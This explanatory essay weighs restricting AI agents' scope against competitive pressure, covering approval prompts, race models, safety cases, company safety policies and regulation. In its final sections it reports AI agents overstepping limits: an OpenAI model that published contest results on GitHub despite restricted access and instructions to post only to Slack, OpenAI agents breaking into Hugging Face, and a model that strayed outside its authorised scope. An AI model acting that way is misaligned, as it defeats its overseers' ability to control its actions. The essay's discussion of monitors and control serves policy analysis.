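Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But users chose which method to use, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

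The check missed 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions drawn from real sessions when Anthropic introduced it. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic said the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Earned trust and habituation may both explain why users abandon approval prompts, since they may be right to drop prompts they were hardly reading. But there is stronger evidence that approval prompts protect people poorly than that watching and interrupting protects them well, because the experiment tested whether people caught a dangerous command and the interruption figures don't measure this.

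Interrupting also suits programming better than payments, because a payment may leave the account before anyone can react. The wholesaler therefore still needs people to approve payments beforehand, and the requests have to keep their attention. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of permission prompts. They probably reject many of those plans out of preference and not because of danger, but the rejections suggest that people read plans. The agent could present a weekly payment list of about 140 invoices, with new suppliers and unusual amounts at the top.

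The wholesaler can also test the clerk who approves payments by occasionally adding a false invoice to the list, set up so that no money can leave the bank. If the clerk catches only one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, the firm should assume that nobody is checking the payments and limit how much the agent can send.

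## Why competition widens what AI systems are allowed to do

The clerk who checks the wholesaler's payments costs money and delays every payment. A rival that lets its agent pay suppliers without a human check saves a clerk's wages and can offer them faster payment in return for lower prices. The wholesaler may then have to drop the check or lose business, even if its managers think the check is worth keeping.

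In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern expects people to replace tool AIs with agents because agents save the time a person would take, and because systems that can act also learn better.

### The cost of waiting for a person

The argument about time rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less, because the other steps come to take up most of the time. Suppose an agent prepares a payment in 9 minutes and a clerk approves it in 1. With invented figures for faster agents:

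| Agent's time | Clerk's time | Total | Time saved by dropping approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 10% |
| 54 seconds | 1 minute | 1 minute 54 seconds | 53% |
| 5 seconds | 1 minute | 1 minute 5 seconds | 92% |

The clerk works as fast as before, but approval now takes nearly all of the total time, up from a tenth. Gwern's own example is high-frequency trading. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, speeding up the trading program can at most double the overall speed, and rivals without that person will trade first. Gwern adds that a firm with few people in the process may struggle to find a fault before losses mount.

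People can also add mistakes. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By Gwern's account, from around 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong move.

Whether the wholesaler should keep its clerk depends on cost as well as speed. Suppose each check takes the clerk a minute, which costs 50 cents. The agent gets 1 payment in 100 wrong, at a cost of 200 euros, and the clerk catches half of these errors. Each check then saves 1 euro on average, twice what it costs. If a better agent gets only 1 payment in 1,000 wrong, the check saves 10 cents and no longer pays for itself. So better agents make approval relatively slower and, at least for errors the firm pays for, less valuable, though the firm's accounts leave out harm to anyone else.

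### What programmers did with agents

Software development is a good place to test this argument because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching each adopter of an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. They compared autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, with agents that write code alongside the developer and agents that work on a task alone.

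Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40 per cent. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding autonomous ones to 180 per cent. The last step, from 2.4 to 2.8 times the original level, is a gain of only about 17 per cent. Models also improved between these generations, so the figures don't isolate the effect of autonomy. Still, developers seem to have gained more from letting AI act than from leaving it to work alone.

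Much less of the extra code reached users. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50 per cent, and the number of software releases by 30. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and they estimate that neither can easily replace the other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). Giving the two equal weight, for illustration, a stage produces

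$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where *X* is the work arriving from the previous stage, *H* is human effort, and both start at 1. If AI raises *X* to 2.8 and people do no more than before, *Y* rises to only 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it to just 1.26. But if the company also doubled *H*, or found software that did as much reviewing as its staff, *Y* would reach 2.27. Once code is cheap to write, a company has a strong reason to automate the checking.

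That would not help if nobody wanted the software. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces and found more new apps overall but no increase in total use. They can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or users haven't found them yet.

One software company did automate much of its checking. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers up to April 2026, when pull requests per active developer reached 2.09 times their earlier level. The paper's main estimate of the increase due to AI itself is 1.46 times the earlier level, and two alternative methods gave weaker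 results. The company placed no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new projects, so most other companies should expect a smaller increase.

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that software reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. On these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew to about nine times what it had been. People reviewed more changes than before, but the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Late in the study, the company began approving some changes automatically.

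The company's target counted merged changes, whether or not anyone had read them. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the skipped reviews may have been catching few problems. But the researchers warn that this measure misses defects, service failures and code that becomes harder to maintain.

### Learning by choosing what to study

Gwern also argues that agents will be better than tools even at answering questions. An agent can behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. Extra options cannot reduce the best possible result, for the same reason that they cannot reduce the worst possible harm. Gwern concedes that an agent needs enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help.

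An agent can also choose what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest of 1,000 temperature settings that spoils a vaccine. A system that chooses its own tests can start in the middle and halve the range each time, so it needs about 10 tests. A system that learns from randomly chosen settings would need roughly 1,000 for the same precision. Gwern finds similar gains when a system chooses which part of a question to concentrate on, how long to calculate, or how to design the next network. AlphaGo first learned from records of human games, but became superhuman by playing against itself.

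Most of these choices require no access to the outside world. AlphaGo's practice games affected nobody, and a technician could run the 10 vaccine tests on the system's advice. The argument gives developers a reason to build systems that direct their own learning, but it supports giving those systems wide access only when the useful data has to come from a live environment.

There is little evidence on that point. OpenAI used the live internet in training, which suggests that it saw some benefit, but it has since switched to stored pages. Language models also still get most of their knowledge by predicting text that people collected for them. The 2026 evidence therefore supports Gwern's argument about the cost of human steps better than the argument about learning.

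### A race between two equal teams

A company might drop a human check once it costs more than it saves. Competition can also make companies drop precautions that all of them would prefer to keep. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this can happen in a simple model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability *c* (its skill at building AI) and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues use *e*, or "enmity", to measure how much a team minds losing.

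The model also fits companies that sell agents, if *s* stands for how tightly a company limits its agent's access and permissions. A tightly limited agent gets less done, so it loses to an equally capable agent with fewer limits.

Suppose two teams know that they are equally capable, and both choose the same *s*. Each wins half the time, so each expects

$$\tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{2}s(1-e) = s\left(1-\tfrac{e}{2}\right)$$

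If one team sets its safety very slightly below its rival's, it is certain to win and its expected payoff is almost *s*. With *s* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.2, matching the rival yields 0.81 and undercutting it nearly 0.9. The rival faces the same choice, so the two undercut each other until *s* reaches 0 and disaster is certain. This happens for any *e* above 0. If both had stayed at complete safety, each would have had an expected payoff of 0.9.

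A team with a known lead can take some care without losing the race. Suppose it leads by Δ and chooses a safety level *s*. Its rival can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below *s*, which is worth at most *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the rival, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. These values are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader can choose a safety level up to Δ/*e* without giving its rival a reason to undercut it. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, that limit is only 0.2.

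Knowing more about one another can make the teams less safe. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. With five teams, it is 60 per cent even when no team knows any capability. AI companies publish test scores for their models, so they are closer to the case where every team knows every capability.

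### Where real markets differ from the race

The model has a single winner, whereas a company that sells fewer agents than its rival still has customers. If it restrains its agents slightly less, it gains only some extra sales but makes all its sales riskier. The model behaves similarly when teams don't know who is ahead, because a small cut in safety then improves a team's chances only slightly. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, safety settles at 0.5, well above zero.

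The winner in the model pays no damages for a disaster. Suppose it has to pay *L*. Winning is then worth *s* − (1 − *s*)*L*, while losing to a safe rival is still worth *s*(1 − *e*). For two equal teams, undercutting pays only while *s* is above

$$\frac{L}{e+L}$$

With *e* = 0.2 and damages of 1.8, the teams stop at 0.9 instead of falling to zero. But a disaster in the model ruins the winner along with everyone else, so a company whose agent harms only strangers, and which never has to pay them, has more reason to cut restraint than the model assumes.

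Customers in the model do not care about safety. A participant in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, objected that an AI system might have to be safe in some respects to work in the real world. This is clearly true of some products, since the wholesaler would not keep an agent that paid the wrong suppliers. But the wholesaler has less reason to pay extra for an agent that leaves other people's websites alone, and it can reward careful sellers only if it can tell which ones they are.

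### What sellers of agents disclose

Buyers can compare some AI agents by capability, but very few by safety, because little safety information is public. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. It looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. For 25 of the agents, the developer disclosed no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about outside testing. Nine agents had published capability scores.

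A blank entry doesn't prove that a developer skipped a test, since Staufer and colleagues used only public documents and developers' replies. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

The Index also records how much freedom agents have. Browser agents, which operate websites for their users, mostly work at the two highest levels of autonomy, where the user is an approver or observer. Perplexity's Comet works on its own once started, while OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying. HubSpot, which sells software for building business agents, requires approval of actions by default, but customers can turn this off for agents that start automatically.

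More and less restricted agents were thus on sale at the same time, which suggests that the least restricted product does not always win. But the Index cannot show how strongly competition favours wide scope. Staufer and colleagues included only agents that could do most of a task independently and make changes through their tools, so a product that only gave advice would not have qualified.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

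Competitors' behaviour has openly influenced at least one company's safety policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

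Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic changed the policy in anticipation of this situation, which it says has not yet arisen. Its reasoning is close to the logic of the race, in which a team gains nothing from caution that lets a less careful rival win.

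The policy still lists safeguards that Anthropic plans to maintain whatever its rivals do. It also lists commitments that apply only when Anthropic is confident that the other relevant developers are following its recommendations for the industry. In the race model, two equal teams that could make and enforce such a deal would both be better off than if they undercut each other. The difficulty is verifying that the other side has kept the deal.

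Besides competition, Anthropic's (2026) February announcement mentioned tests that could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, slow government action, and future security requirements that no company could meet alone. The announcement also contains evidence that companies have sometimes restrained themselves despite competition. Anthropic had introduced stricter safeguards by itself in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one. A company that is weakening a promise has an interest in stressing outside pressure, so these examples are more credible because they count against Anthropic's own case.

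### Companies that held back

Several companies slowed down later in 2026 without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI interrupted frontier training in August and again in September. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026).

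These decisions show that competition does not eliminate restraint, but they are weaker evidence that developers are willing to fall behind. Both of OpenAI's interruptions were short and followed incidents in which its agents had got past their limits. An agent that ignores its limits is also a poor product, and its developer may be held responsible for the damage. Caution and commercial interest may therefore have favoured the same decision in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. A model that customers liked and that endangered only other people would be a harder test of developers' restraint.

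On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed to the first step on its own and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match it. Neither company committed to slowing down alone. Outside evaluators need not delay a company much, but in the race model, a company that slows down while a rival does not puts itself at a disadvantage. Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, so even an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI would have left out a large competitor.

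### Users who switch to open-weight models

Even if all the leading companies agreed on restrictions, their customers could avoid them by running open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that these models were about four months behind the leading ones. Restricting a leading model's newest skill may keep that skill from the public for only about four months, although the delay could be longer or shorter for some skills. For routine work such as booking appointments, an older model may already be good enough.

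Switching can even make a restriction harmful. Suppose 1,000 firms want agents that make payments unattended. If a developer supplies and monitors the agents, 10 of the firms have a serious accident each year. If the firms run open-weight models with no monitoring, 30 of them do. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that if the developer refuses to supply such agents, firms that don't switch keep their clerks and have no accidents:

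| Firms that switch | Serious accidents a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 200 | 6 |
| 333 | 10 |
| 500 | 15 |

The refusal reduces accidents only if fewer than a third of the firms switch. If unmonitored agents were ten times as dangerous as monitored ones, the limit would be a tenth. A developer could reduce switching by offering an intermediate product, such as an agent that pays known suppliers unattended, up to a fixed weekly total.

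Many firms would probably stay anyway, because running a large model themselves takes expensive hardware and skilled staff, and they would have no supplier to call when something breaks. People who intend harm have more reason to accept these difficulties. Restrictions on leading models therefore work best against careless users and those with little determination. They mainly delay the rest, though a few months may be enough for the owners of vulnerable software to repair it.

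Switching to another model does not undo the restrictions that a developer places on its own work. If a wholesaler moves to an open-weight model, OpenAI's unreleased models are still cut off from the live internet during training. Customers could weaken that restriction only indirectly, if OpenAI lost so much revenue that it decided to drop the restriction to avoid the delay.

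## The argument for restricting scope and the objections to it

A limit on AI systems does little good if customers can avoid it by switching to another model. This is one of several things that have to go right for restriction to work. The full argument needs five premises:

1. The harm an AI system could do grows with its scope.
2. Developers cannot yet verify that a general agent's goals are safe.
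3. They can verify limits on its scope more easily.
4. Most of the benefits survive those limits.
5. Competing developers will all keep to the limits, or somebody can make them.

The worst-case result supports the premise about harm, since extra options can raise the worst possible harm but never lower it. The race model casts doubt on the premise about competitors, since two equal developers undercut each other's precautions unless something enforces an agreement between them. Most of the remaining disagreement is about what developers can verify and what would be lost by restricting AI systems.

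### Verifying an agent's goals

In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tried smaller ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as wanting "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* says the run restarted on 28 August, ten days after the hold was announced. Ten days is a short time to learn about a model's goals, and OpenAI was also checking its safeguards during them. Still, a leading developer had evidently decided that it did not know enough about how its own model would behave.

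Developers mostly judge an AI system's goals by how it behaves in tests, and this method works worst for agents that run for a long time. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an agent does something its user would forbid once in every 10,000 steps. A tester who gives it 100 tasks of 20 steps each has about an 18 per cent chance of seeing this at least once, while a customer who gives it a single task of 5,000 steps has a 39 per cent chance.

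That calculation assumes a constant rate, which may be too optimistic. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs until it trained them specifically to do better.

One objection is that being unable to verify an AI system's goals is not evidence that the system is dangerous. Nobody can verify a surgeon's goals either, and hospitals still let surgeons operate. But a surgeon has worked under supervision for years, treats one patient at a time and can go to prison. A new AI model is more like a surgeon who finished training last month and is about to start work in 10,000 hospitals at once, and a hospital would be more cautious about that surgeon. Trust can still grow by degrees. If an agent has handled bookings well for a year, that is some reason to trust it with bookings and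 a weaker reason to trust it with payments. When a new model replaces it under the same product name, that trust has to be built up again.

### Verifying limits on an agent

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long had to write safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists the arguments an AI developer might use: that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the system could cause one but can be trusted not to. For much more powerful systems, the developer might have to rely on the judgment of AI advisers that have proved credible.

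Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, make a distinction that bears directly on restriction. A control-based claim is that something outside the model prevents an action, whereas an intrinsic claim is that the model itself could not or would not take it. A refusal can support either kind of claim. If training taught the clinic's model to refuse requests for other patients' records, the claim is intrinsic. If a separate filter blocks the reply, it is control-based. For the clinic, the two kinds might look like this:

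| Claim about the clinic's agent | Kind | What a tester would check |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot reach the payment account | Control-based | Whether any login or network route leads there |
| It can use only four approved tools | Control-based | Whether calls to anything else fail |
| It will not disclose another patient's record | Intrinsic | Its replies to a large sample of messages |
| It has no aims beyond the current task | Intrinsic | Its behaviour over long runs, and any evidence from inside the model |

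Lee and colleagues class the arguments for both kinds of claim as mainly deductive, meaning the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For example, an agent with no route to the network cannot send data over it, and an agent that refuses every harmful request will refuse the next harmful one.

However, some of these premises are easier to check than others. A tester can list the agent's network routes and try each one. Checking that the agent refuses every harmful request would mean trying every message anyone might write, and a tester can try only some of them. Lee and colleagues therefore ask for evidence from behavioural tests as well as from the design. The difference between these two checks is the main reason to think that developers can verify limits more easily than goals.

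The advantage is smaller than it looks, because a control-based argument also depends on what people do. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the argument starts from the premise that a system could cause serious harm. Anyone making the argument must then show that restrictions stop the system from using its capabilities, that nobody will modify it so that it can use them, and that nobody will steal its parameters. No test of the system can establish what people will do to it later. An intrinsic claim that the model cannot cause serious harm, however people modify or use it, would hold even for an open-weight model, but it is much harder to establish.

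Limits can also change without anyone noticing. Many firms run agents on a model that its supplier can update at any time, and an ordinary software update may add a new tool. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies relevant to AI safety cases and found that at most a tenth linked their claims to monitoring after deployment.

Checking a limit on a system like the clinic's is still much easier than checking the system's goal, because staff can try a forbidden login and see it fail. The difference in difficulty may be small when a model is better than its testers at finding faults, but nobody seems to have measured it.

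### What survives restriction

An AI system that reads medical scans needs very little scope. It receives an image and marks suspicious areas, and a radiologist decides what to do about them. It doesn't need internet access, a payment account or the ability to plan beyond the current image, so a hospital loses almost nothing by withholding them.

Requiring a person to approve each step can greatly slow an agent that runs a laboratory for weeks. Suppose an agent is looking for a better battery material, each experiment takes an hour, and each result determines what to try next. Working alone, it can run 168 experiments a week. If a scientist has to approve each one and works from nine to five on weekdays, it can run 45, including one she approves as she leaves each evening. A search of 900 experiments would take 20 weeks instead of a little over five.

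The scientist could instead approve a range in advance, such as 30 named chemicals, temperatures below 80 degrees and no more than 10 grams at a time. The agent would choose freely within that range and stop for approval whenever an experiment fell outside it. Lee and colleagues use the term envelope-constrained for the corresponding claim that the system is safe within tested limits and halts or hands over to a person before leaving them. If one experiment in 50 falls outside the range and waits an average of 15 hours for approval, the agent completes about 129 experiments a week, and the search takes seven weeks.

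Most of the speed therefore remains if someone can describe a safe range beforehand. This is easier for a routine search than for exploratory work, where the most valuable experiment may be one that nobody had considered.

Some long, unattended work needs hardly any access to outside systems. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim in geometry about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians can check such a disproof, and finding one does not require access to a bank account or other people's websites. Limits on access would have done little to hinder this work, but a limit on how long the model could work might have prevented the result. The premise that most benefits of AI would remain under restrictions is therefore more plausible for limits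 on access than for limits on autonomy.

Aguirre goes further and expects tool AI to transform medicine, science and education without AGI. *Engineering the future* opens by offering "all of the benefits without the risks". This is surely too strong, because the laboratory loses time even with a well-chosen range, and Aguirre accepts elsewhere in the essay that tools would still be disruptive and carry their own risks.

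### Gains that restriction would delay

Some people think the benefits lost by restricting AI systems would outweigh any reduction in risk. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) summarises this view before rejecting it. Supporters of the view hope that AGI would help solve problems such as hunger and climate change and bring large economic gains.

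If a new medical treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, a rule that delays it by two years would lead to 200,000 deaths that the treatment would have prevented. Few people would trace those deaths to the rule, even though they would be as real as deaths in an accident.

The usual answer is that a catastrophe could kill far more people. Two hundred thousand is 0.0025 per cent of a world population of 8 billion, so if we count only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.0025 percentage points.

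That threshold is so low that it seems to strongly favor restriction, but the same reasoning would justify delaying almost any technology that somebody thought had a tiny chance of causing disaster. The reasoning also assumes that the rule lowers this chance. If rivals abroad build the same system on the same date, the rule may result in 200,000 deaths without making disaster any less likely.

A better answer is that few proposals would give up AI altogether, so the relevant loss is the difference between a restricted system and an unrestricted one. That difference is close to zero for the scan reader and about two weeks for the laboratory. Mitchell and colleagues similarly reply that even AGI, if anyone builds it, should remain under some human control. Their argument works only if the large gains do not depend on removing that control, and they offer little evidence for this. Someone who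 expects most of AI's value to come from work that no person could follow, let alone approve, has no reason to be persuaded.

### Stopping short of full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues, who worked at Hugging Face, want developers to stop short of one particular kind of system. They grade agents by how much of a program's course the model controls:

| Level | What the model controls |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing: the program only displays its output |
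| Router | Which of several paths the program takes |
| Tool call | Which function the program runs, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next and when to stop |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs |

They then considered 14 values, such as privacy, accuracy and efficiency, and judged how greater autonomy would affect each. They found that higher levels of autonomy increase the risks to safety, security and privacy, and increase both benefits and risks for efficiency and assistance. They based these judgments on earlier research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, and did not count how often agents at each level had caused harm.

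They argue against the highest level because an agent there is no longer limited to code that its developers chose. At the other levels, developers can leave out any code that would let an agent contact strangers. An agent that writes its own code can create functions that nobody anticipated, which greatly increases what it could do.

But the levels alone are a poor guide to danger, because they do not reflect what the functions do. The clinic's versions (b), (c) and (d) could all be multi-step agents, although one can only read the appointment book and another can pay out money. An agent that writes and runs programs on an isolated computer would be at the highest level but might be much safer than version (d).

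Mitchell and colleagues' argument also depends on what "fully autonomous" means. If it covers any agent that writes and runs code, they are objecting to products such as Claude Code, which programmers now use every day. Their fuller definition adds that the agent does this "beyond predefined constraints". On that reading, they object only to agents without effective limits, which few developers would say they are building. The incidents of 2026 give this narrower position some support, because several agents got past constraints that their developers had set.

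Mitchell and colleagues also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The example supports requiring human control over irreversible decisions. This rule would cover some simple programs and exempt many agents that write code.

Their research priorities include finding new ways to confirm that an agent stays within its intended limits and cannot override them, so they do not assume that these limits are already easy to verify.

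### Aguirre's proposed legal limits

Aguirre wants governments to impose limits by law, starting with computing power. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a cap of 10²⁷ calculations on the computing that goes into a model, mainly in training, and a cap of 10²⁰ calculations per second on running it. A group of computers working at that speed would perform 10²⁷ calculations in about 116 days.

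He chose computing power because inspectors could measure it. Anyone can copy software, but only a few companies make the specialised chips, and those chips could enforce some rules automatically. For example, a chip could connect only to approved chips, or stop working unless a regulator renewed its licence.

The chapter also proposes strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Their developers would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove negligence, and a victim could recover the full amount from any of the companies responsible. Executives could face personal liability for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, small or demonstrably safe, with a safety case that an official agency or accredited auditor had approved.

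Regulation would later add requirements that depend on how many of the three properties a system has in strong form:

| Strong properties | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A guarantee that the risk of major harm is below a set level, and a permanent off switch |
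| Any number, if above a computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The ban in the last row would stay in place until an international agreement lifted the cap. Since nobody can yet give the guarantee in the row above it, the scheme would in effect prohibit releasing full AGI for now.

The exemption for passive systems may cover far fewer systems than it appears to. Aguirre counts a system as passive only if it could take very little action by itself "even under modest modification". A few lines of code can turn a capable language model into an agent, so hardly any such model would qualify. The scan reader would be exempt anyway because it is narrow. The developer of a highly capable general chatbot would have to accept strict liability or prove that its system was safe, which some supporters would regard as the purpose of the law.

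Caps on computing power miss other dangers. Aguirre acknowledges that computing power is a rough guide to capability, which is a rough guide to risk. A model below the cap could draft letters or control a payment system, and the cap would treat the two uses alike. He also expects that the cap will have to be lowered as algorithms improve. He defends the caps as a backstop against the most extreme systems, and argues that a rough limit inspectors can check is more useful than a precise one they cannot.

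Liability deters too little when the possible damage exceeds what a company is worth, because the company cannot lose more than it has. If a company worth 1 trillion euros caused 20 trillion euros of damage, other people would bear 95 per cent of the cost. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong tool for preventing harm on that scale. He proposes it because legislators could clarify it quickly, while a regulator was being set up.

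### Learning from limited use

OpenAI argues that some failures appear only when people use a system, so developers should release it to a few people first and watch closely. Its evidence comes from employees' use of the long-running model that disproved the Erdős conjecture.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, and had restricted its access to the outside world. The contest's instructions were to submit publicly on GitHub, and the model did. Earlier models had given up when they met the restriction. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record attempts cited it.

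OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole session, not just single actions, and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

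This is partly an argument for restriction, since the lessons came from a small group of users, close monitoring and the power to stop. Unlike Aguirre, OpenAI treats limits as temporary. It also has a good answer to anyone who would keep a system in testing until it is proven safe. The existing tests had missed these failures, and more of the same tests would probably have missed them too.

But learning from failures is acceptable only while the failures are small. OpenAI could close a public submission, although other contestants had already read it. A leak of medical records would have been harder to reverse. Such failures may also affect people who never agreed to take part.

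Other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face earlier in July, before OpenAI published its account. The breach shows that a developer can learn to contain one use of its models while another goes badly wrong. It happened during an evaluation, so it is not evidence that monitored use by employees had failed.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi doubts OpenAI's assumption that AI can remain a "mere tool" under human direction. If he is right, what developers learn from systems they can pause may be of little use with systems they can't. The same doubt applies to Aguirre's tool AI, and he answers that the law should stop developers from building anything else.

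### What the rules require now

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and it uses scope to help decide which models need the most attention. Annex XIII lists what the European Commission should consider when deciding whether a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", including the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to, as well as computing power and the number of users. The developer of a model that poses systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce those risks, secure it and report serious incidents, but the Act sets no maximum for the model's autonomy or tools. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Aguirre would make reporting compulsory from the same threshold and cap training at 10²⁷ calculations.

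The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter lists a model's access to tools, computing power and physical systems, and the level of human oversight, as sources of risk for developers to consider. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must still comply with the Act and show that they do.

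Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, comes closest to the restrictions that the clinic and the wholesaler might adopt. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools, data and autonomy before deployment, and to require human approval before important steps, such as irreversible actions. It also warns that people may come to trust an agent too readily and approve whatever it proposes. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

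Some binding rules also apply inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how OpenAI applies the EU Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, internal use where a model might get around oversight. Rules limited to released products would not have covered the long-running model, which only OpenAI's employees were using.

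In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced that OpenAI wanted to work with the US Congress on mandatory national safety rules based on capability. Such rules could require careful testing of the most capable models. But if they considered only capability, they would not distinguish between a clinic that used a model to draft replies and one that let the same model pay refunds without supervision.
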